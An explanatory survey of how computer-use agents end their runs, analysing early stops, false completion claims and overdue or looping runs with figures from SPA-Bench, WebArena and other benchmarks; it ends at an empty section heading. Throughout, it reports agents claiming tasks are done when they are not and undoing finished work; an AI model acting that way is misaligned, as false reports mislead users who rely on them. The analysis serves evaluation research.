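# Stopping too early and running too long: two distinct failures of computer-use agents

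## How a computer-use run ends, and the ways it can end wrongly

A computer-use agent is a program, built around a large AI model, that operates a computer through the interface a person would use. It receives screenshots and sends back clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. People use such agents to fill in web forms, test software or collect prices from shopping sites. The agent has to decide for itself when to stop, and it can make the mistake of stopping while work remains or carrying on after the work is done or has become hopeless.

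A run is one attempt at one task, from the first screenshot to the end; some papers call it a trajectory or an episode. The harness is the software around the model that takes screenshots, carries out actions and enforces limits. Google's developer guide describes the loop in four steps. The harness sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a left click at a given point. The harness performs the action. It then takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the cycle repeats from the model's reply. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for running its Claude models this way, describes the same loop, except that Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The harness runs them in order until one fails.

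*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, models the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t the computer is in a state s_t, which includes everything on it, such as open windows, files on disk, cookies and settings. The agent receives an observation o_t, usually a screenshot, sometimes with a text listing of the controls on the screen. It picks an action a_t, and the computer moves to a new state s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), where T describes how the software responds. The state determines whether the task is done, but the agent has access only to the observations.

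A run can end in five ways. The agent can make a completion claim, its signal that the task is done. It can declare the task impossible. It can use up its step budget, the maximum number of actions the harness allows. A technical failure can end the run, such as a browser error or a badly formatted reply from the model. Or a person can stop the run.

Xie and colleagues gave the first two endings their own actions, DONE and FAIL, alongside a WAIT action for when the screen is slow. In the companies' sample programs, the run instead ends when the model's reply contains no further action, which a comment in Anthropic's code describes as "task complete". But a model also stops acting when it has a question or is stuck, so OpenAI tells developers to inspect the last output, which may be an answer or a request for help. With a harness like this, somebody has to read the closing message to know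 whether the model is claiming to have finished.

The budgets in these examples are small: five turns for Google, ten for Anthropic, 20 for OpenAI, and 15 steps in the original OSWorld experiments. Turns and steps aren't quite the same, since one turn can include several clicks. The programs also handle the limit differently. OpenAI's raises an error with an instruction to look at the last result. Anthropic's returns the conversation history whether Claude finished or ran out of turns, so the calling program has to check the last entry to tell which happened.

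Human interruption includes the user pressing stop, but the software can also trigger it. A safety system in Google's tool can hold an action until the user confirms it, or block it outright. A developer can also give the model a tool that returns control to the user, for example when a login code is needed.

### One delivery address, several endings

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to change the delivery address in an online shop account to 14 Mill Lane and save it. The form's Save button is below the visible part of the page. After a successful save, a green notice appears for a few seconds, and the new address shows up in the account's address book.

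The agent stops correctly if it types the address, scrolls down, clicks Save, opens the address book, finds 14 Mill Lane there and then says the task is complete.

In a false completion, the agent makes the same claim, but the final state is wrong. The agent might type the address, see it in the form field, and report success without clicking Save. *CANDID* (2026), a paper on keeping small local agents on course, describes a similar run in which an agent that had to share a document by email wrote the message and proposed to finish before clicking Send. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, an agent told to save a Word file as a PDF found the export menu and chose PDF but missed the final Save.

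The agent might also give up, reporting that the shop does not allow the change when it didn't find the Save button only because it never scrolled. If the shop really had no way to change an address, the task would be infeasible and the same report would be the right ending.

The other wrong endings happen when the agent runs too long. Suppose the agent saves the correct address, but the green notice vanishes before the next screenshot. The agent may click through the account menus until its budget runs out. Or it may reopen the form, which the browser has filled in with the old address, and save that over the new one. In another case, the save fails because the form requires the postcode in a different format. The agent keeps clicking Save and getting the same red message until the harness cuts it off. This last case is futile continuation, in which the agent keeps acting on a task that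 it has not completed and is no longer advancing.

An agent that keeps running can also undo finished work. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) gives the example of a phone agent that, when asked to turn on Bluetooth, may keep tapping the switch and turn it on and off. The final state then depends on whether the budget allows an odd or an even number of taps. An Excel agent in *Are We There Yet?* created the new sheet the user wanted but did not signal that it was done, and went on creating extra ones.

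| How the run ended | New address in place at the end | New address not in place at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion claim | Correct stop | False completion: never saved, saved wrongly, or saved and then undone |
| Agent declares the task impossible | Mistaken report of failure on a finished task | Giving up, if the shop does allow the change; a correct ending, if it does not |
| Step budget runs out | Overdue termination: saved, then more actions | Futile continuation, real progress cut short, or a save later undone |
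| Error | Finished, but no claim | Unfinished, and no claim |
| Human stops the run | Finished, but no claim | Unfinished, and no claim |

When a failure in the right-hand column comes without a completion claim, the user can see that the run did not finish, unlike with a false completion.

An agent that saved the address at step 6 falls in the "correct stop" cell whether it claimed completion at step 7 or step 25. A run that saved the address and then undid the change shares a cell with a run that never saved it. This is because the table, like most scoring, is based only on how the run ended. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a manual review of agents' web runs, separately flags whether a run reached the requested state before it stopped. *Termination Lag* (2026) seeks the same information about coding agents, including when the result first became correct and whether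 it stayed correct.

### Too early and too late

Not every false completion is a stop that came too early, but some benchmarks treat them all that way. *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024), for example, flags premature termination whenever a smartphone agent claims completion and the result is wrong.

In a variant of the example, the agent misreads 14 as 41, saves 41 Mill Lane and claims completion. If the shop locks an address after one change, further steps could not have fixed the error. If the shop allows more edits, further steps would have helped only if the agent had used them to reread the request, because an agent that checked the address book would have found the 41 it expected. The run that never clicked Save, by contrast, was missing one click.

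Premature termination, in the strict sense, means that the agent itself ended the run while the task was undone and could still be done. This covers the missing click and the needless giving up. Like the missing click, the wrong house number is a false completion, but a longer run is not the obvious remedy. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because a last check against the user's original words might have caught the 41, and whether to count that check as "more steps" or as better reading is partly a matter of taste.

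How much this matters depends on what kinds of false claims agents make. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, sorts them into five kinds. Two look like early stops: the agent skipped a required part of the task, or it claimed completion without confirming that the result had persisted. Two others look like mistakes in the work, as in the house number example: the agent put the result on the wrong device or in the wrong folder, or it produced the right file with the wrong contents. The fifth, in which several devices must all end up in the right condition and some have not, could be either. The rate of false completions is therefore at most an upper bound on the rate of claims made too early, and it excludes runs in which the agent gave up.

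A run that exhausts its budget is also easy to misread. The agent may have finished long before, been repeating the same steps, or been making slow but real progress when the harness cut it off. Only the first case is overdue in the narrow sense that Chen and colleagues use. A larger budget would let the slow agent finish, but the looping agent would keep looping, and the agent that had already finished would have more chances to break something. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding the causes of agent failures, separates "termination miss" (carrying on past completion) and "step loop" (repeating steps), and lists both alongside premature termination. Loops and slow progress have the same outcome, so telling them apart usually requires reading the agent's actions.

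### Why the screen does not settle it

An agent has a harder time than a person telling whether a task, such as changing an address, is finished, mainly because a screenshot shows so little of the computer's state. A document with unsaved changes can look almost exactly like a saved one, and a completed form may still be unsubmitted in a background tab.

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, a paper on agents for clinics and back offices, turns this into a small theorem. Let Y be 1 if the task is done and 0 if it is not, let O be a single screenshot, and let S be what the visible pane shows. If the deciding fact lies off-screen, then I(Y; O | S) = 0: given what the pane shows, the screenshot carries no information about whether the task is done. For any checker that looks only at that one picture, it follows that

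Pr(pass and Y = 0 | S) = Pr(pass | S) × Pr(Y = 0 | S).

Dividing both sides by Pr(pass | S) shows that the share of passes that are wrong equals the share of undone tasks among all runs that look like this. If one in five such runs never saved the address, one in five passes is wrong, and a stricter checker would pass fewer of these runs without changing that proportion.

The theorem is close to true by definition, since it assumes that the screenshot doesn't show the deciding fact. An agent also has more than one screenshot, and its history may show whether it clicked Save. Even if it did, the address may not have been saved, because the server may have refused it. Checking again helps, and Abrich lists several ways to do it: open the relevant view, reopen or query the saved record, or consult a log. Each check takes more steps, so an agent that keeps checking risks running too long.

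Poor observation can directly cause that opposite error. Abrich first reported that agents that were restarted after a crash often entered a record a second time, but he later withdrew the finding. Those agents had received only the form controls and links, without the page's text or any memory of what they had seen, so they often could not tell that the record was already there. When he gave them the text and the memory, the duplicates disappeared.

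Timing makes things worse because the interface can change while the agent is still thinking. Chen and Wang (2026) study this problem in *One Step, Four Clocks*, and two of the failures they describe closely fit the address example. In one, the evidence disappears before the agent observes it, as the green notice did. In the other, the agent acts on an old picture of the screen although a newer one exists. For example, it sees the old address half a second after clicking Save, deliberates, and clicks Save again after the page has updated. Their experiments concern clicks that must land in time, so it takes a small inference to apply them to stopping.

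Harnesses deal with slow pages mostly by pausing. Anthropic's sample waits half a second after a click. Google's gives the page up to five seconds to load, then waits one more. A fixed pause is a guess about how slow the application will be. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 36 kinds of trouble in agent workflows, lists "UI Not Ready" for actions on controls that have not finished loading. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) found that some tools that describe the screen to the model keep reporting the underlying page while a dialog or a loading state covers it. If the shop asks "Use this address for current orders too?" in such a dialog, the agent may never see the question.

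Some of these errors happen because the agent fails to check the screen, rather than because it misreads it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step. OpenAI places part of the responsibility on the developer, whose program should check the saved result before reporting success.

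Whether a task counts as done can depend on how it is checked. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of individual interface controls, accepts only committed results, so some tasks require the agent to click Save, Apply or OK. OSWorld's harness saves some files itself after the agent ends the run, so on those tasks an agent could edit a spreadsheet, stop without saving, and still pass. On a user's machine, the file on disk would be unchanged.

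### One success rate, two different agents

Most benchmarks report the share of runs that end in the right state. Xie and colleagues score each run at its final step. A run gets 1 for reaching the right result or correctly declaring an infeasible task impossible, a fraction for a partial result on some tasks, and 0 otherwise. A false completion and a futile loop both get 0, while a run that goes on too long but ends in the correct state can get the same 1 as a run that stops promptly.

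Two hypothetical agents each attempt the address task 100 times and end with the right address 60 times, so both have a success rate of 60%. Agent A claims completion in every run, so 40 of its claims are false. Agent B never makes a false claim. It stops correctly in 45 runs, saves the address but continues to the step limit in 15, and loops without saving it in the remaining 40.

A's user receives 100 messages saying that the address has changed and cannot tell which 40 are untrue. B's user receives 45 messages, all true. The other 55 runs were cut off before B reported anything, though the new address is in place in 15 of them. The outcomes of those 55 runs don't record what B would have reported. *CodeActionBench* (2026) notes the same problem with robot agents, where a forced ending leaves the agent's final judgement unobserved. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studies agents in simulated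 houses, likewise warns that an aggregate success rate hides stopping failures.

The two agents also need different fixes. An instruction to check the address book before finishing might turn some of A's false claims into correct stops. The same instruction could make B's overlong runs even longer. Doubling the step budget would not help A, which always stops on its own.

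## SPA-Bench: the two errors measured on smartphone tasks

Two agents from 2024 come close to the hypothetical A and B. Both used GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model that year, and attempted the same 150 tasks on an Android phone. M3A claimed completion in 127 runs, and 31 of those claims were false. SeeAct, originally built for websites, claimed completion in only 30 runs, 3 of them falsely. It ran out of steps in 116 runs, and in 32 of those it had already completed the task.

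These counts follow from the rates that Chen and colleagues published for SPA-Bench in October 2024. They tested 11 agents on 340 tasks in English and Chinese, most of them within a single app. Seven of the agents used GPT-4o, each with different software around it. The other four used smaller models fine-tuned for operating phones, and they completed so few tasks that little can be learned from their stopping errors. All 11 agents are old by now, so the method of counting is more useful today than their 2024 scores.

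A program decided whether each run had succeeded. On single-app tasks, it first searched the screenshots for text that a human annotator had marked as signs of success. If that text was present, GPT-4o judged the run from its screenshots and actions. The harness separately recorded whether the run ended because the agent claimed completion, reached the step limit or hit an error. The two termination rates combine that record with the verdict on success.

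### Two rates with two denominators

The definitions are:

premature rate = false completion claims / all completion claims

overdue rate = runs that hit the step limit with a correct final state / all runs that hit the step limit

The premature and overdue rates each cover only some of an agent's runs. SeeAct's premature rate is 3/30, or 10.0%, but only 2.0% of its 150 runs ended in a false claim of completion. Its overdue rate is 32/116, or 27.6%, and those 32 runs are 21.3% of all its runs. M3A's premature rate is 31/127, or 24.4%, and its overdue rate is 0/23. Subtracting the premature rate from 1 gives claim precision, the share of completion claims that are true, which is 90% for SeeAct and about 76% for M3A.

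The success rate can be rebuilt from these pieces:

successes = claims × (1 − premature rate) + exhausted runs × overdue rate + successes among runs that ended in an error

For SeeAct this gives 30 × 0.900 + 116 × 0.276 = 27 + 32 = 59 successes, or 39.3% of 150. For M3A it gives 127 × 0.756 + 23 × 0 = 96, or 64.0%. The last term, for runs that ended in an error, is unnecessary for these two agents but necessary for AppAgent. AppAgent's claims and exhausted runs account for 47 successes, but its published success rate corresponds to 51, so four of the 25 runs that ended in an error must have reached the right state first.

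Chen and colleagues report their rates to three decimals, which is precise enough to convert each rate to a whole number of runs. The table gives these counts for the seven GPT-4o agents on the 150 single-app tasks in English.

| Agent | Claims | False claims (premature rate) | Step limit reached | Correct at the limit (overdue rate) | Ended in error | All successes | Successes with a claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
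| M3A | 127 | 31 (24.4%) | 23 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 96 (64.0%) | 96 (64.0%) |
| T3A | 106 | 39 (36.8%) | 44 | 6 (13.6%) | 0 | 73 (48.7%) | 67 (44.7%) |
| MobileAgentV2 | 87 | 29 (33.3%) | 63 | 7 (11.1%) | 0 | 65 (43.3%) | 58 (38.7%) |
| SeeAct | 30 | 3 (10.0%) | 116 | 32 (27.6%) | 4 | 59 (39.3%) | 27 (18.0%) |
| MobileAgent | 55 | 6 (10.9%) | 95 | 9 (9.5%) | 0 | 58 (38.7%) | 49 (32.7%) |
| AppAgent | 49 | 17 (34.7%) | 76 | 15 (19.7%) | 25 | 51 (34.0%) | 32 (21.3%) |
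| AutoDroid | 89 | 44 (49.4%) | 51 | 4 (7.8%) | 10 | 49 (32.7%) | 45 (30.0%) |

SeeAct completed 59 tasks and MobileAgent completed 58, but MobileAgent reported finishing 49 of those tasks and SeeAct only 27. A leaderboard based on success counts would not show this difference.

### Success with and without a claim

SPA-Bench gives full credit for a correct final state even if the agent didn't recognize that it had finished. Under a stricter rule that also requires the agent to claim completion, SeeAct's success rate falls from 39.3% to 18.0%, and its rank drops from fourth to last of the seven agents. M3A stays at 64.0% because it claimed completion on every task it completed. AutoDroid, previously last, passes AppAgent and SeeAct.

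The stricter rule seems closer to what the user needs from an agent that works unattended, although a heavy enough penalty on false claims would still put SeeAct ahead of M3A. SeeAct's 32 overdue runs ended because the harness stopped them, and with a larger budget the agent would have kept tapping. There is still a case for the lenient rule, since someone who asked for Bluetooth to be turned on and finds it on has got what they wanted.

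Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) adopted the stricter rule in *MobileBench-OL*, a benchmark of 1,080 tasks in Chinese phone apps. A run succeeds only if it meets all the task's conditions and ends with a "Complete" action. If it meets the conditions but reaches the step limit, they label it overdue and score it as a failure.

Whether overdue runs count as successes decides one of SPA-Bench's comparisons. On 340 tasks in less common apps, MobileAgentV2 beats UI-TARS, a model trained to operate interfaces, by 114 successes to 112. UI-TARS also had 22 overdue runs on those tasks, and MobileAgentV2 had none. If those runs counted, UI-TARS would win by 134 to 114.

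### Whether fewer false claims mean more overruns

Chen and colleagues interpret their results as a trade-off in which a lower premature rate tends to go with a higher overdue rate. This is plausible because an agent that requires strong evidence before claiming completion will make fewer false claims, but will also more often fail to recognize that it has succeeded.

Three of the agents fit this trade-off well. SeeAct has the lowest premature rate and the highest overdue rate, M3A has a higher premature rate and no overdue runs, and MobileAgent falls between them on both. The trade-off is uneven, though. MobileAgent's premature rate is less than one percentage point higher than SeeAct's, while its overdue rate is 18 points lower.

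The other four agents fit this pattern poorly. M3A has lower rates of both errors than T3A, AutoDroid, MobileAgentV2 and AppAgent, which could not happen if the agents differed only in how much evidence they required. In 12 of the 21 possible pairs among the seven agents, the agent with the lower premature rate has the higher overdue rate, barely more than the half expected by chance. Without SeeAct, this holds in six of 15 pairs.

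M3A gets more tasks right, which by itself lowers its premature rate, so the lower rate doesn't show that M3A is better at telling when a task is done. Suppose two agents judge completion equally well, each claiming it after half of their failures and nine tenths of their successes. The agent that succeeds more often will have the lower premature rate, because a larger share of its claims will follow successes. If the runs without a claim all reach the step limit, it will also have the higher overdue rate, because a larger share of those runs will be correct.

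Dividing by the number of runs with each outcome, instead of the number with each ending, removes most of this effect. The next table shows how often each agent claimed completion when it had succeeded and when it had failed.

| Agent | Successful runs that ended in a claim | Failed runs that ended in a claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M3A | 96 of 96 (100%) | 31 of 54 (57%) |
| T3A | 67 of 73 (92%) | 39 of 77 (51%) |
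| AutoDroid | 45 of 49 (92%) | 44 of 101 (44%) |
| MobileAgentV2 | 58 of 65 (89%) | 29 of 85 (34%) |
| AppAgent | 32 of 51 (63%) | 17 of 99 (17%) |
| MobileAgent | 49 of 58 (84%) | 6 of 92 (7%) |
| SeeAct | 27 of 59 (46%) | 3 of 91 (3%) |

The trade-off looks much stronger here than in the published rates. M3A claimed completion on every task it did correctly, but also on more than half of the tasks it failed, a larger share than any other agent. It may therefore have a lower premature rate than T3A because it does more of the tasks correctly, and a lower overdue rate because it claims completion more readily.

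AppAgent is the exception. MobileAgent declared completion in a larger share of its successful runs than AppAgent did, and in a smaller share of its failed runs. This holds even without the AppAgent runs that ended in errors. So agents seem to differ in how well they detect completion, as well as in how readily they stop, but this table's evidence for a difference in detection comes from this one pair of agents, not from M3A's lead over all the others.

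Even this comparison is imperfect, because the run ends when the agent claims completion. An agent that stops one tap short turns a likely success into a failure, so how readily it claims completion affects how many failures it has.

On the 310 tasks in Wu and colleagues' base set, UI-TARS claimed completion 202 times, and 57 of those claims were false. Its successor, UI-TARS-1.5, made 243 claims, of which 54 were false. By SPA-Bench's definitions, the premature rate fell from 28% to 22%, and the overdue rate fell from 23 of 108 exhausted runs to 7 of 67. These lower rates may not reflect better judgement about when to stop, because the share of failed runs that ended in a claim rose from 40% to 47%. The newer model completed more of the tasks, but it was also somewhat more likely to claim completion when it had failed.

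### What the two rates miss

SPA-Bench's overdue rate covers only runs that reach the step limit, so a late claim of completion still counts as a correct stop. Chen and colleagues also report how many steps successful runs took relative to a person, but this figure averages over all of an agent's successes, so it doesn't separate late claims from inefficient routes or overdue runs.

The step limit also affects which runs count as overdue. Suppose a person needs five steps for a task, and an agent finishes it at step 6 but would not claim completion until step 13. If the limit is twice the human count plus one, the harness cuts the agent off after step 11 and the run is overdue. MobileBench-OL allows three times the human count, so the agent would reach step 13 and receive full credit. Two benchmarks that define overdue runs the same way can therefore report different overdue rates for an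 agent that behaves identically on both.

The overdue count also excludes runs in which the agent finished the task and then undid it. Any such SeeAct runs that reached the step limit are among the 84 that ended there in the wrong state, and the rates do not distinguish them from runs that looped or progressed slowly. Barring mistakes by the success detector, the 32 overdue runs are therefore a lower bound on how often SeeAct continued past a finished task. M3A's count of zero could also be too low, since some of its 23 exhausted runs may have passed through the correct state.

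The samples are also small. SeeAct made 3 false claims out of 30, so a 95% confidence interval for its premature rate runs from about 2% to 27%, which includes M3A's 24.4%. SeeAct's lower rate could be due to chance. The difference in overdue runs, 32 of 116 against 0 of 23, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Then there are errors in the success detector. Compared with human judgements, it reached an F1 score of 0.926 on the English single-app tasks and 0.884 on the Chinese ones. F1 combines two kinds of mistake, passing a failed run and failing a successful one:

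F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of successes the detector recognised, FP is the number of failures it counted as successes, and FN is the number of successes it missed. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives (FP + FN) / TP = 2(1 − F1) / F1. For every 100 successes it recognised, the detector gave about 16 wrong verdicts in English and about 26 in Chinese.

The detector's mistakes affect both termination rates. If it misses a success that the agent claimed, a correct stop is counted as a false completion. If it passes a failed run that hit the step limit, an ordinary failure is counted as an overdue termination. One mistake of the first kind would change SeeAct's premature rate by more than three percentage points and M3A's by less than one. F1 alone does not show which kind of mistake is more common, so it cannot be used to correct the rates.

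In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, people reviewed all 1,080 runs by UI-TARS-1.5 and found that the automatic check had marked 5 failed runs as successes and 22 successful runs as failures. A few of the early terminations it reported were therefore probably correct stops.

### What later benchmarks kept

Later work has kept the idea of counting the two errors separately more than it has kept SPA-Bench's formulas. MobileBench-OL has both categories but reports each as a share of all runs, which can reverse a comparison between models. On its 60 longest tasks, UI-TARS claimed to have finished 9 times and was wrong 8 times, while the newer UI-TARS-1.5 claimed to have finished 24 times and was wrong 15 times. Early terminations therefore rose as a share of all runs, but the premature rate as SPA-Bench defines it, the share of these claims that are false, fell from 89% to 63%.

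*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a phone benchmark with some deliberately vague instructions, also defines early and delayed termination over all tasks. A language model checks each run for actions taken after the goal was reached, so in principle it can catch late claims of completion that SPA-Bench would miss. However, the main table adds the two errors into a single rate, which ranges from 54.2% to 90.0%.

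That total hides the contrast they describe in the text, where MobileAgentV2 tends to stop at once when an instruction is unclear, while another agent, AutoGLM, keeps trying. A task can also count as both a success and a termination error. One version of an agent called Fairy has a success rate of 40.4% and a termination error rate of 73.3%. These add up to 113.7%, so at least 13.7% of its tasks must have counted as both, presumably because Fairy kept going after it had finished.

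*MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests desktop agents on materials-science software and reports a measure close to SPA-Bench's premature rate. Its "false termination rate" is the share of agent-ended runs that failed. This is slightly broader than SPA-Bench's measure because an agent can also end a run by declaring the task infeasible, so giving up needlessly also counts. *MatToolBench* doesn't define an overdue rate.

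*PSPA-BENCH* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests phone agents on personalised tasks, cites SPA-Bench as an example of evaluation by a coarse binary success signal. That description omits SPA-Bench's two termination rates. PSPA-BENCH itself measures progress through the task, time and cost.

Chen, Li and Qin (2026), in *From Interaction to Capability*, ran a new memory system on the hardest of SPA-Bench's three levels of English single-app tasks. With GPT-4o, the same model as in 2024, the system completed 57.0% of them, compared with 42.0% for M3A and 12.0% for SeeAct. It treats text in a form as a draft and a click on Save as an attempt, and it marks the result as saved only when a confirmation appears on the screen. This should prevent false completions in particular, but the comparison gives only success rates, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better stopping.

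## Web tasks: agents that stop at a partial result

Web agents sometimes stop partway through a task, for instance after finding the right page but before using it. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on live websites, describes three ways this happens. The agent may simplify the task in its reasoning, so that reaching a page and filling in a form becomes just reaching the page. It may plan an action but fail to carry it out, then later read the plan in its history and assume the action happened. Or it may get stuck and lower its standard for what counts as finished.

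In one example, an agent had to track a rebate at Menards, an American hardware chain, given a customer's name, house number and zip code. It needed to find the tracking page, enter these details, submit the form and read the status. The agent found the "Track Your Rebate" page but stopped before filling in the form. It treated the task as finished "because the user has been guided to the correct section for submission".

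This looks like simplification, since the agent replaced "track the rebate" with "show the user where to track it". But the agent also mentions overcoming difficulties with the website in its reasoning, so it may have lowered its standard because of them. A run can fit more than one of the three descriptions, and the agent's own account is the main evidence for choosing between them. Pan and colleagues didn't count how often each occurred.

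Pan and colleagues tested what happens when a separate model judges whether the task is complete. Without a judge, an agent using GPT-4 completed 22 of 130 tasks when it could continue for up to 1.5 times the length of a human demonstration. It completed 18 with GPT-4 as the judge and 11 with the version of GPT-4 that reads images. They attribute the drop partly to overconfidence about completion and partly to bad feedback accumulating in the agent's memory. When they gave the GPT-4 judge notes based on human annotations of what each task required, the agent got through more of the necessary steps than it had without a judge (52.3% against 46.9%), but it still completed only 16 tasks.

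They also scored how closely each ending matched what a person would do. A completed task earns 1 point if the agent signals completion and 0.95 if it doesn't. An incomplete task earns the fraction of necessary steps done if the agent claims completion, and 0.8 times that fraction if the harness cuts it off. An agent that has done half the steps therefore gets 0.5 for a false claim and 0.4 for a visible failure, even though the visible failure seems better for a user who relies on the agent's report.

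### Asking the agent to check again

An obvious remedy for stopping too early is to make agents look again before the run ends. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Thinking vs. Doing* on 62 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that hosts its own copies of a shop, a forum, a map and other sites. The agent used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and had up to 30 steps per task, although most tasks need only about six. Whenever it gave a final answer, the harness prompted it to pause, check the page and think again. It could then confirm the answer, revise it or carry on working.

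One such check raised the success rate from 23.8% to 26.1%, averaged over three runs. That is one or two more tasks out of 62, which could easily be chance. Further rounds of checking brought the rate to at least 28%, but too many rounds confused the agent and lowered the rate again. Making the agent reason for longer before each action, or choose by majority vote among several proposed actions, gained less for the same computation. Shen and colleagues argue that the agent gets new information from the website by acting, while further reasoning only reorganizes the information it already has.

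One of the revised answers closely resembles the delivery-address example. The agent had seen the desired address in the address book and claimed the task was complete. On the second look, it noticed that the task asked it to change the address, and it decided to click the edit button.

A second look can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Shen and colleagues saw this happen and suggest it as the reason why success fell on map tasks, but they don't report how often it happened. Their other figures allow a rough upper limit. The agent changed its action after about 25% of the checks, so at most about 25 runs in 100 could have changed outcome. The net gain was 2.3 runs in 100. Taking both figures at face value:

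repaired − spoiled = 2.3

repaired + spoiled ≤ 25

spoiled ≤ (25 − 2.3) / 2 ≈ 11

So the check may have spoiled almost no runs, or it may have spoiled 11 in 100 while fixing 14. We can't tell which from the success rate, and the difference matters a lot for an agent that handles orders or payments.

Even with the check, about three quarters of the runs still failed. The check must have missed many wrong answers, unless most of the failing agents never reached an answer.

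### Training with a growing step budget

Shen and colleagues then looked at how training affects stopping. They had the agent attempt many tasks and trained the model to imitate only the successful runs. With a budget of five steps during training, the model had only short runs to imitate, and the resulting agent often stopped too early in tests that allowed 30 steps. With a budget of 20, the successful runs included a lot of wandering, and the agent at first learned to go back and try random links as if those actions had produced the success.

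To solve this, they started with a budget of 10 steps and raised it to 30 as training went on. They compared this with fixed budgets on WebArena and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites.

| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Success on WebVoyager (427 tasks) | Success on WebArena (812 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed budget of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed budget of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
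| Budget growing from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Training with the fixed budget of 30 made the agent worse on WebVoyager. With the growing budget, runs became shorter at first, then longer as the limit rose. Asking the agent to check again helped most early in this training, when it still tended to stop too soon, and less once it had learned to keep going.

The longer runs lowered success on some sites. On WebVoyager's Amazon tasks, the agent trained with a growing budget succeeded 48.3% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the agent trained with a fixed budget of 10. On GitHub, the rates were 45.2% and 70.9%. The growing-budget agent sometimes left a site to search on Bing instead of using the site's own filters, and what it found there led it off task.

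Training also did not fix the lowered standard that Pan and colleagues had described. When asked for a GitHub repository from 2022, the trained agent found one from 2021, noted that it didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. A larger budget would not have helped, because the agent already had the information it needed to reject the answer.

In *WebGym*, a large training environment for web agents, cutting training budgets from 15, 30 and 45 steps for easy, medium and hard tasks to 10, 20 and 30 raised peak success on unfamiliar websites from 38.2% to 42.9%. These shorter budgets cover the same range as Shen and colleagues' growing budget. The two results are compatible if agents learn to quit when trained with five steps and to wander when trained with very long budgets. Discouraging repeated actions that had no effect also raised success in *WebGym*, from 33.0% to 34.5%.

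### How many failures are early stops

Success rates can't show whether these methods reduced early stopping or improved something else, so the failures have to be sorted by type. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* has the most detailed breakdown. Human reviewers examined 102 failed runs by an agent using GPT 5.5 with a 25-step limit, after setting aside 12 runs that the automatic check had wrongly failed. They labelled each run with the earliest error that seriously reduced its chance of success.

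In 24 of the 102 runs, that error resembled an early stop: 13 premature answers, eight incomplete forms or edits, and three unsupported guesses. In 57 runs, the agent repeated itself or ran out of steps while still exploring. The largest group was 32 runs in which the agent scrolled up and down without learning anything new. The remaining 21 runs mostly involved invalid commands, wrong choices or clicks that did nothing. This grouping is approximate because the labels describe how the trouble began, and an agent that kept scrolling may have ended the run with a guess.

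The reviewers could also trace progress in 40 of the failed runs that reached the step limit. None of these runs had completed the task at any point, and their peak progress averaged 56% of the task. So these agents had not kept running after finishing the task, as SeeAct often did on phone tasks, although any runs that did so could be among the successes.

Raising the step limit from 15 to 25 did not obviously help this agent. Without written guidance on how to use the sites, it succeeded on 58 of 165 tasks at the lower limit and 57 at the higher one. Each task was run only once at each limit, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

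Newer agents may fail in different proportions. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted web applications, with a limit of 50 steps. The two best agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3%.

With a much smaller model, repetition can be by far the most common outcome. *BrowserForge* (2026), a paper on a system for running many browsers in parallel, analyzes 100 runs by a model with 4 billion parameters, using fixed rules to assign each run one outcome. In 71 runs the agent kept clicking, going back or scrolling to no purpose. Eight runs reached the 30-step limit while still making plausible progress, nine met an access block such as a CAPTCHA, one contained no action, and 11 ended cleanly. The rules have no category for false completion, so the analysis can't show how many of the repetitive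 runs ended in one.

Early stops are more prominent in *GTA* (2026), which generates tasks that require information from several pages. In a sample of 100 failed tasks, 40 involved early stopping and 90 involved failing to reach every required page, so at least 30 involved both. For example, an agent that answers after reading one of three required pages has stopped early and missed two pages. But the 90 also include agents caught in navigation loops, and *GTA* reports no separate count of exhausted budgets to compare with the 40 early stops.

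Other classifications mix the two errors more directly. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) separates agents that stop with a wrong answer from agents that get stuck repeating themselves. But it applies its rules in a fixed order, so an agent that loops and then gives a wrong answer counts only as having stopped wrongly. Another of its categories combines opposite stopping errors, since it includes both agents that reached the right page but never tried to end the run and agents that quit almost immediately.

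*WebNavigator* (2026), which gives an agent a map of each website, counts exhausted budgets separately. They account for 9.1% of its failures on WebArena with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it groups misjudged completion with wrong answers, bad formatting and missed constraints under "execution failure". That category makes up 58.7% of failures, and early stopping could account for almost any share of it.

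### Wrong pages, missing filters and double submissions

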